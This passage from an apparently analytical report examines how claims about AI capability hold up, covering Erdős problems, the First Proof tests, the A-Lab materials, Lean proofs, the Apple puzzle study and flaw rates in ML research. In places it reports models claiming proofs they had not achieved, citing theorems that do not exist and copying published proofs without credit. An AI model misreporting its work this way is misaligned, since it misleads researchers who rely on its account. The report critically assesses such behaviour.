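As more people depend on AI, it also gets harder to find people willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The second design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would deter even more of those who like AI and need more participants to detect the same effect.

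Surveys are faster and cheaper than trials. In 2026, METR surveyed people about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. It describes surveys as a flawed but useful addition to other evidence. The main flaw is that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Developers in the 2025 trial, for example, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

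## Expert review of claimed scientific and mathematical discoveries

A new discovery has no answer key, so experts have to judge it. A discovery claim has four parts: the result is correct, it is new, it answers the question people were asking, and the AI did the work. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. In several well-known cases from 2025 and early 2026, the answer was correct but someone had published it years before.

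### Old answers to open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than a thousand of them on a website that marks each as open or solved. A problem marked "open" may already have been solved. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one.

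In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The solutions were correct, but GPT-5 had found them in published papers that Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted the post.

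A few days later Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it understates how hard the answers were to find. The solution to one problem was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Another solution was in a paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem and used different terms for the same ideas. Mark Sellke of OpenAI had earlier accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open", and a claim that GPT-5 could find forgotten papers would also have been accurate.

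An old proof is harder to spot when a model reproduces it without giving a source. Bubeck and colleagues include a warning from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code. After several false arguments, the model produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and the two researchers worked out the other half. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When someone asked the model about the question afresh, it cited Alon's paper. Anyone about to announce a discovery can run the same check in minutes, although finding no earlier paper doesn't prove that the result is new.

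Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price also missed an old answer. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to Erdős problem 333 that they had obtained from an AI model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site traced the answer to a 1977 paper by Erdős himself, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. After AI solved problem 397, people found that it had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

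In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and this claim held. The program Aristotle confirmed that the proof was logically sound. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after feedback on a first attempt, and that the solution was in the spirit of the question, which users of Bloom's site had needed to reconstruct. Nobody had found the same result in the literature, though Tao noted that similar results with similar proofs existed. The discovery was real but small, and Liu describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

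### Successes and attempts

One solved problem is weak evidence of ability if nobody knows how many the system tried. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's complaint that AI developers announce their successes and not their failures. Developers also often leave out the cost and the amount of human help.

A team led by Google DeepMind did report its failures. In January 2026 it described running its Gemini model on 700 of the problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a trivial or unintended reading of the question. The other 13 answered the questions Erdős had meant to ask, but most of those problems already had published solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports five apparently new solutions and eight old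 ones, while Quanta Magazine reports four and nine.

Checking only the logic would have given a count of 63 successes. Checking the meaning as well reduced the count to 13, and a literature search reduced it to no more than five, less than 1% of the problems the team started with.

Tao also keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems. Between October 2025 and early 2026, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, but Scientific American reports that most of this help was literature search. A forecaster who counted the 100 as new proofs would have badly overestimated what the models could do at the time.

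Later attempts with known denominators had higher success rates:

| Attempt | Problems tried | Reported new solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 or 5 | Under 1% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The problems differ between rows, so the rows don't form a clean trend. DeepMind's May team used only problems that people had already written in formal logic. Bloom picked the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős for their interest and difficulty from those still open in August 2026. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none of them. OpenAI's 4,000 problems came from across mathematics, and its 372 successes include partial solutions. Counting only the 63% that the company classed as full solutions would lower its success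 rate to about 6%.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) surveyed nearly 33,000 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. Those that credited AI with a substantial contribution contained 717 mentions of named open problems, and 71% of the problems were described as fully resolved. But a language model assigned those labels from the authors' own descriptions, and the survey probably leaves out most failures, because people seldom write a paper about a problem that their AI system failed to solve.

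### First Proof

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, which rules out most previously published answers. In February 2026 it released ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. On February 14 OpenAI posted ten answers from an unreleased model. Howlett (2026) reported the same day, in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later OpenAI conceded that its answer to problem 2 was probably wrong and lowered its estimate to at least five correct answers.

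OpenAI first described six of its answers as likely, but not certain, to be correct. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by mid-March experts thought five of them were correct, along with about six answers from Google's Aletheia system.

It was less clear how much the AI had done alone. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after hearing from experts, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. In the organisers' own tests, the best public models had solved only two of the ten problems, and outside groups with more elaborate setups solved one more. Better unreleased models or human help could explain the gap. Google said that nobody had intervened in its system's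 work.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human input after the start. Thirty specialists then refereed the answers without knowing which system had produced them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, give the verdicts and costs:

| System | Answers that passed | Cost |
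|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| UCLA's system | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Princeton's system | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and the UCLA system both used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as their main model and added software that checked and extended its work. UCLA's system passed on the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at about 40 times the cost. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because of errors in its connection to OpenAI. Since ChatGPT alone had solved that problem, the organisers thought ProofCouncil probably would have too. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, puts the best score at "six or seven" for a different reason: some answers were on the borderline between passing and failing.

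The failures show why non-specialists struggle to judge such proofs. All five of ChatGPT's failed answers gave a citation instead of proving the hardest step. On problem 4, the model attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, and Guth's paper did not contain it. On problem 5, the model cited a real result but wrongly claimed that it held everywhere. The result held only almost everywhere, meaning there could be exceptions. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding that error.

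Some of the answers that passed were less original than they looked. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them never cited it, and one followed parts of it line by line, including the labels. The organiser Lauren Williams called the lack of citations "egregious" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). But ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 was correct, differed from the human proof and established a slightly stronger intermediate result.

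The organisers took two steps that made the test harder than a random sample of ordinary research questions, so six out of ten is not the success rate to expect on such questions. They had tested the problems on slightly weaker settings of the same models, which solved none of the ten. They also dropped two candidate problems that could be answered quickly from published work.

The scores rose quickly. First Proof (2026) reports that in October, ProofCouncil solved 9 of 10 new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved 7 on its own. Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total. The exact gain is uncertain because the new problems may have been easier or harder than June's, but every one was solved by at least one system. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers.

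### The A-Lab's new materials

A referee can follow a proof line by line, but experts in chemistry have to infer from measurements what a laboratory has made, and they can infer wrongly even when the experiment went as planned.

In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, described the A-Lab in *Nature*. In this laboratory, software chose recipes for inorganic compounds, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other software then identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged. The researchers reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel.

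Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the software had fitted many of the patterns poorly. They also argued that the target compounds had been predicted without accounting for disorder. A compound may be predicted to have two metals in separate, fixed positions in the crystal, but in a real sample the metals may share those positions at random, and this disordered version is often a known material. The two versions can give very similar diffraction patterns, so software that looks only for the predicted compound may report a success.

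The A-Lab team replied that a person could analyse the data better than its software, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the automation, since the robots did plan and run the experiments, but it gives little support to the claim of finding new materials, which depended on the analysis. If Leeman and colleagues are right, none of the 41 claimed discoveries is valid. Forecasters could still learn something about laboratory robots from the A-Lab, but they should leave it out of any count of new materials.

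### Proofs that held

The unit-distance result of May 2026 passed expert review for correctness, novelty and relevance. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, to at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit. For some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*, more than n^(1+δ) pairs are one unit apart.

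Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". The model had used ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem before. Within weeks, people had improved on the result, and four mathematicians used related methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Outsiders can't judge how much human guidance the model had, because OpenAI didn't publish the prompts.

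Two still larger results came with formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed.

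### What a formal proof settles

A Lean proof starts from a precise statement of the theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or results already proved. Lean can also list the axioms a proof relies on, so reviewers can check for extra assumptions. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, barring a fault in the kernel. Citations like ChatGPT's in First Proof would fail at once, because Lean accepts a cited theorem only if someone has proved it in Lean.

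This matters most for proofs that are too long to read. The first version of the Riemann proof has about 17 million lines. Reviewers didn't have to read them all, but they had to confirm that the theorem's statement and definitions were right and then run the checker. Lean's community certified the proof the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed it with his own computer checks, which also covered a 76,000-line version.

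The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone types "even prime" instead of "even number". No even prime is greater than 2, so the statement would be true only because it covers no numbers. Lean would accept a very short proof, but it would bring Goldbach's conjecture no closer to a solution. Jiang and colleagues stress that checking a proof and checking its translation are separate jobs.

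In September 2026 OpenAI released a roughly 230,000-line Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement captured the informal one. The theorem also allowed an outside force to act on the fluid, which the famous prize problem does not. Experts expected the version with a force to be much easier. A reader who saw only "Navier–Stokes" and "verified" could have thought OpenAI had solved the prize problem.

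The risk is much smaller when the formal statement is short and uses standard definitions. In October OpenAI also proved that the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick.

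A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new or who deserves credit for it. OpenAI provided Lean proofs for all ten results in its "Ten Advances" of August 2026, but researchers in the field suggested that some of the key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. For the Unique Games Conjecture, the best evidence of originality came from Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked on the problem for years and said the proof contained a completely new construction. Credit for the Riemann proof is shared. Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end, so the result is excellent evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the model would have done alone.

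An error in the write-up of a proof doesn't necessarily invalidate the result. A note in August 2026 identified a misprinted lemma in "Ten Advances", and the result still held after the correction. Mathematicians routinely repair small mistakes in human proofs too, so forecasters should check whether an error affects the theorem before discounting the claim.

The rest of OpenAI's October release will take longer to judge. It consisted of 722 papers on the 372 problems in the table above, and only 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider that many repairs normal for mathematics at this level. Liu reports that a checking system he helped develop found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI papers it examined, though he doesn't say how many of the mistakes were serious.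 Three withdrawals out of 372 would be a very low failure rate, but it is a minimum, because specialists had had only four days to read the papers.

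## Claims of AI failure that also shrank

Like any capability claim, a claim that AI cannot do something combines a measured result with an inference from it. In this case, people infer an inability from a low score. The score can be wrong because the questions or marking were faulty. It can also be accurate for one model but a poor guide to how the next will perform. A forecaster who scrutinizes only claims of AI success will end up too pessimistic about what AI can do.

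### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason step by step before answering and reported that their accuracy collapsed once a puzzle became large enough. The study came from Apple researchers, including some who had worked on GSM-Symbolic. Newspapers covered the result widely, and critics of AI took it as proof that the models could not really reason.

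The researchers chose puzzles because models may have seen contest problems in training, and because a puzzle can be made harder one step at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
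| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Rises roughly in line with the number of blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without step-by-step reasoning, along with OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

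The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, their reasoning also got shorter, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues thought these results might reflect a fundamental limit on how far such models can reason.

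The quickest rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It pointed out that Apple's larger river-crossing puzzles, on which the models scored zero, have no solution. These puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat with three seats, which can get at most five pairs across.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi needs very long answers. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and each move takes about ten. Apple allowed 64,000 tokens, which is enough for twelve disks (4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens) but not for thirteen (about 82,000 tokens). But most models had already failed by nine disks, which need only 511 moves. Lawsen replied that models sometimes stop before reaching the limit, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

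When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the request was much easier, because the standard program for this puzzle is probably in every model's training data. The rebuttal also needed correcting, because an early version gave the wrong number of tokens per move and assumed that models had to write out far more than they did.

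In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than twelve disks. They did not say outright that the crossings had been impossible, only that the "puzzle dynamics" change at that size. They also gave two good answers to the criticism. Most models failed from three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings, so impossible puzzles can't explain those failures. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for a limit on length to explain.

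The mistakes may not reveal a limit on reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks almost never. This would look like a collapse in ability even though the model's accuracy on each move hadn't changed. Schaeffer and colleagues explain sudden jumps in ability in a similar way. But a constant error rate probably isn't the full explanation, because Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

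*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. When the test included only solvable river crossings, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. These puzzles need little planning, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, and repeating this gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The model did have to write out this long answer without mistakes.

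Gemini struggled most with river-crossing puzzles that had four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Apple had used for its three-pair puzzle. Apple's reply was therefore right about the models Apple had tested, but not every reasoning model of the time failed this way.

The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so no single answer had to be long. It still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

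Apple's researchers also did not let the models write and run code. They compared this to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand. That is a sensible way to study reasoning, but forecasters predicting what people will accomplish with AI should also look at tests that allow the usual tools.

### Olympiad proofs

By early 2025, leading models could match top students in mathematics contests that ask only for a final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also write full proofs. They gave the models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), one of the hardest contests for American high school students, starting within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced judges marked each solution out of 7.

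The best of the 11 models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Among the models available before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 25% and none of the others reached 5%. The seven weakest models together produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Gemini cited theorems that the judges could not find. Some mistakes seem to have come from training that rewards a single final answer. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition, then gave 2 as its final answer.

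Petrov and colleagues concluded that models were still far from rigorous reasoning at olympiad level and that closing the gap would take substantial advances. Within four months, a version of Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The score was high enough for a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants win. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit, and the contest's coordinators marked them.

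OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. Willison (2025) noted that both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that its model worked under the same rules as the contestants, without tools or the internet.

The gold medals came from models that the public could not yet buy, and Google had given its model extra training, a collection of good solutions and some general hints. The medals therefore did not show that Petrov and colleagues had marked anything wrongly. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on contests as soon as the problems come out, reports that publicly available models still scored below 40% on the same olympiad's proofs. The spring result was still a reasonable guide to what customers could get in July, though it understated what the leading companies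 could do.

The USAMO study tested general-purpose chatbots, so its results did not rule out a strong performance by other kinds of AI. Forecasters could have seen this from the previous year's results. Two specialised Google systems had together scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although people had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems took up to three days.

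A publicly available model came close to full marks on the 2026 USAMO. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports MathArena's scores as 95% for GPT-5.4, 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also says top models had scored "near-zero" a year earlier, although Gemini had scored 25% then.

Three AI models graded the 2026 proofs. AI graders had been far too generous the year before. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9. The newer graders may also have been somewhat generous, but they still scored the models almost 50 points apart, so they were not passing everything.

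### Old models in new papers

Academic papers take much longer to appear than new models do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far behind the tested models were. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT" and found 112,303 records dated from January 2022 to April 2026. A DeepSeek model then read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The study's five main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and most of the papers were either about medicine or outside all five.

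Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. For the 12,668 papers where they could make this comparison, they calculated how far the strongest model in each paper scored below the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

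Most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. The size of the gap depends heavily on that assumption:

| Date of the tests | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 points |
| Assumed to be 180 days before publication | 10.45 points |
| Assumed to be 365 days before publication | 3.83 points |
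| Stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 points |

The first three rows use stated dates where available. The last row contains no guessed dates, but researchers who report their dates may also choose their models more carefully. It seems safe to conclude that the typical paper tests a model that is already behind, but not that the model is a full generation behind.

The gap grew by about 4 points a year. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, and the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast. In early 2026 the most common choice was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, although many of these papers said only "ChatGPT" and the researchers had to guess the version.

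Readers can allow for an old model if they know which model was tested. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. The DeepSeek model sorted the abstracts, and the researchers corrected for its mistakes using 231 papers that two people had also labelled. The estimate would be 50% using only one person's labels and 59% using only the other's. The odds that an abstract would generalise rose by about 23% a year.

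A model's settings matter as well as its name. Of the papers available in full that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was on. A doctor who reads that "AI" failed at diagnosis may therefore be unable to find out whether the researchers tested a leading model with reasoning on or a cheap one with it off.

Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative findings would test models further behind than papers with positive ones, but the data did not confirm this. The difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to +0.20. The study therefore does not support the idea that sceptics pick weak models to get the answer they want.

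Even so, age probably weakens negative findings more than positive ones. A newer model can usually do what an older one could, and it may well succeed where the older one failed. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how old the evidence was but did not rerun any of the evaluations, so it is unknown how often newer models succeed where older ones failed. A conclusion drawn from an old model can still be true of the latest one.

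### Different faults, opposite errors

Exaggerated successes and exaggerated failures tend to go wrong in different ways:

| Part of the test | Can make AI look too capable | Can make AI look too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The answers were in the training data | The question is impossible or leaves out a requirement |
| System tested | A special version that customers can't use | An old or cheap model |
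| Conditions | Many attempts, with only the best reported | A poor prompt, no tools or too little room to answer |
| Grader | It accepts wrong answers | It rejects correct ones |
| Comparison | A badly tuned older method or hurried people | A retest that is harder than the original |
| Conclusion | A good exam result becomes skill at a job | One model's failure becomes a limit on all AI |

Some tests both understate and overstate what models can do. The coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs but also contained problems that models had memorised. A check on earlier results can also introduce errors. The pictures in ImageNetV2 were unintentionally harder than those in the original test, which made older scores look more inflated than they were.

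If a model's high score came from leaked answers, the claim that it had the ability was wrong from the beginning, even if a later model acquires that ability. A failure, however, can be measured correctly and later become outdated, as happened with the USAMO scores. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down may also be outdated, since its follow-up trial pointed towards a speedup, though with much weaker data.

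Researchers can check whether a failure is out of date by giving the same questions to a newer model, but that model may have trained on them. MathArena avoided this by using the next year's olympiad, though those problems may have been easier or harder than the previous year's.

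## How often claims shrink and how long it takes

Epic's sepsis model, the A-Lab and OpenAI's Erdős announcement are well known partly because someone found fault with them. A collection of such cases can't show how often claims shrink. For that, a forecaster needs a base rate, meaning the share of a defined group of claims that later shrank. People often mistake one of three other figures for it:

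- The flaw rate is the share of audited results in which the auditors find a fault.
- The reversal rate is the share of those faulty results whose conclusion changes when someone corrects the fault.
- The audit rate is the share of all claims that anyone audits.

Suppose developers announce 1,000 results and outsiders audit 100 of them, an audit rate of 10%. The auditors find faults in 60 of the 100, a flaw rate of 60%. Correcting the faults changes the conclusion in 15 of those 60, a reversal rate of 25%. A journalist could accurately write that most audited results had faults, or that outsiders had overturned only 1.5% of all results. We can't tell from either figure how many of the other 900 would shrink if someone checked them.

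### Surveys of flawed research

The best-known count of flawed papers comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who in 2023 combined 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in 294 papers. They called this count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers had read the papers without checking the code. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, later reached 648 papers, drawn from 41 reviews in 30 fields.

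The total of 648 is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers were examined, and the list doesn't give that number for 21 of the 41 reviews. The other 20 covered 1,014 papers and found problems in 560 of them, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% of 122 brain-imaging papers to all 17 papers on satellite imaging. But 55% is not a base rate for research that uses machine learning, because reviewers probably looked where they expected trouble, and a review that found no problems would not be on the list.

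The count also depends on what the reviewers regard as a flaw. The 2022 preprint of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* counted 329 papers, including all 62 in a review of radiology and all 30 in a review of computer security. The 2023 version included only 16 of the radiology papers and 22 of the security papers, so the total fell even though Kapoor and Narayanan had added two reviews. They had apparently stopped counting papers that only had flaws other than leakage.

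The security review, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), looked for ten common pitfalls in 30 papers, chosen from four leading conferences to represent a decade of work. Every paper had at least three. The data were at least partly unrepresentative in 90% of the papers, and 73% had some form of leakage. This doesn't mean that all 30 results were wrong, because the pitfalls ranged from training on test data to ignoring how an attacker might fool the system.

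Arp and colleagues tested how much such pitfalls can matter in separate experiments in four areas of security. In one, they trained a program to detect malicious Android apps, using harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 96% of the malicious apps, but only 85% when both kinds came from Google Play. One of the program's five strongest signs of a harmless app was Google Play's web address, so it had partly learned to recognise the store. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one.

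These experiments show that the pitfalls can inflate results, but they don't give a reversal rate for the 30 papers, because Arp and colleagues did not correct and rerun each paper's experiments.

Kapoor and Narayanan's study of civil-war prediction gives a reversal rate, but for only 12 papers. Their search found 124 papers, and these 12 were the ones that predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had errors, and correcting the errors changed each paper's main conclusion. In one paper, the complex model's AUC lead over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

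All four papers that had claimed a clear win for complex models contained errors, and none of the other eight did. The flaw rate was therefore 33% overall but 100% among the striking claims. Twelve papers are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but we would expect a difference in this direction, because an error that inflates a score also makes a paper more likely to report a striking result. Forecasters mostly hear about striking results, so a field's average flaw rate may understate the rate among the claims they hear.

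The other eight papers were not necessarily reliable. Nine of the 12 gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One reported an AUC of 0.85, but its test data included only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

### Papers that others can reproduce

A different kind of survey measures how often results can be reproduced. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to reimplement the methods in 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. A paper counted as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speedups, the new result only had to be within the same order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speedup could confirm a claim of 700-fold. Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

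Some of the other 36.5% may have made sound claims but left out a detail that Raff needed. A claim that was reproduced can still be wrong, because the new code can repeat the original leakage or weak baseline. Raff made all the attempts alone and chose the papers by interest, so the rate may not apply to the whole field. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and Raff found no link between a paper's age and its chance of being reproduced, which is some evidence against the idea that older research was more reliable.

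Benchmarks have a better denominator. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The team selected these from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences, using keywords, a language model and then human reviewers. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 32.4% included a human baseline. The 16% figure mentioned earlier, for articles that used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates, comes from the same review.

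These figures measure how often researchers leave out a safeguard, not how often the results are wrong. A benchmark without a confidence interval may still rank two models correctly. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements. When a second person reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Surveys of criticism are the least useful for estimating a rate. For *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues gathered about 110 publications that mainly discuss faults in benchmarks, starting with one critical article and following its references and the later works that cited it. This is a good way to learn what can go wrong, but it would produce a long list of faults whether they were common or rare. More than half of the publications date from 2023 or later, which could mean that benchmarks got worse, or only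 that there were more benchmarks and more critics.

None of these surveys measured the audit rate for headline AI claims.

### How much flaws inflate a result

In published studies that use models to diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech, reported accuracy tends to fall as the number of people in the study rises. A model trained on more data should do at least as well as one trained on less, so this pattern gives some evidence of how much the reported accuracies are inflated.

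Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, explain this with a formula for the accuracy y that a team measures with data from n people:

y = A + αn^β + w

A is the accuracy the method would approach with unlimited data. α and β are negative, so true accuracy starts below A and rises towards it. The last term, w, is the measurement error. It averages ζ/√n, because teams that reuse a small test set tend to fit it too closely, and it varies by chance with a standard deviation of c/√n. Teams then publish only if y is high enough.

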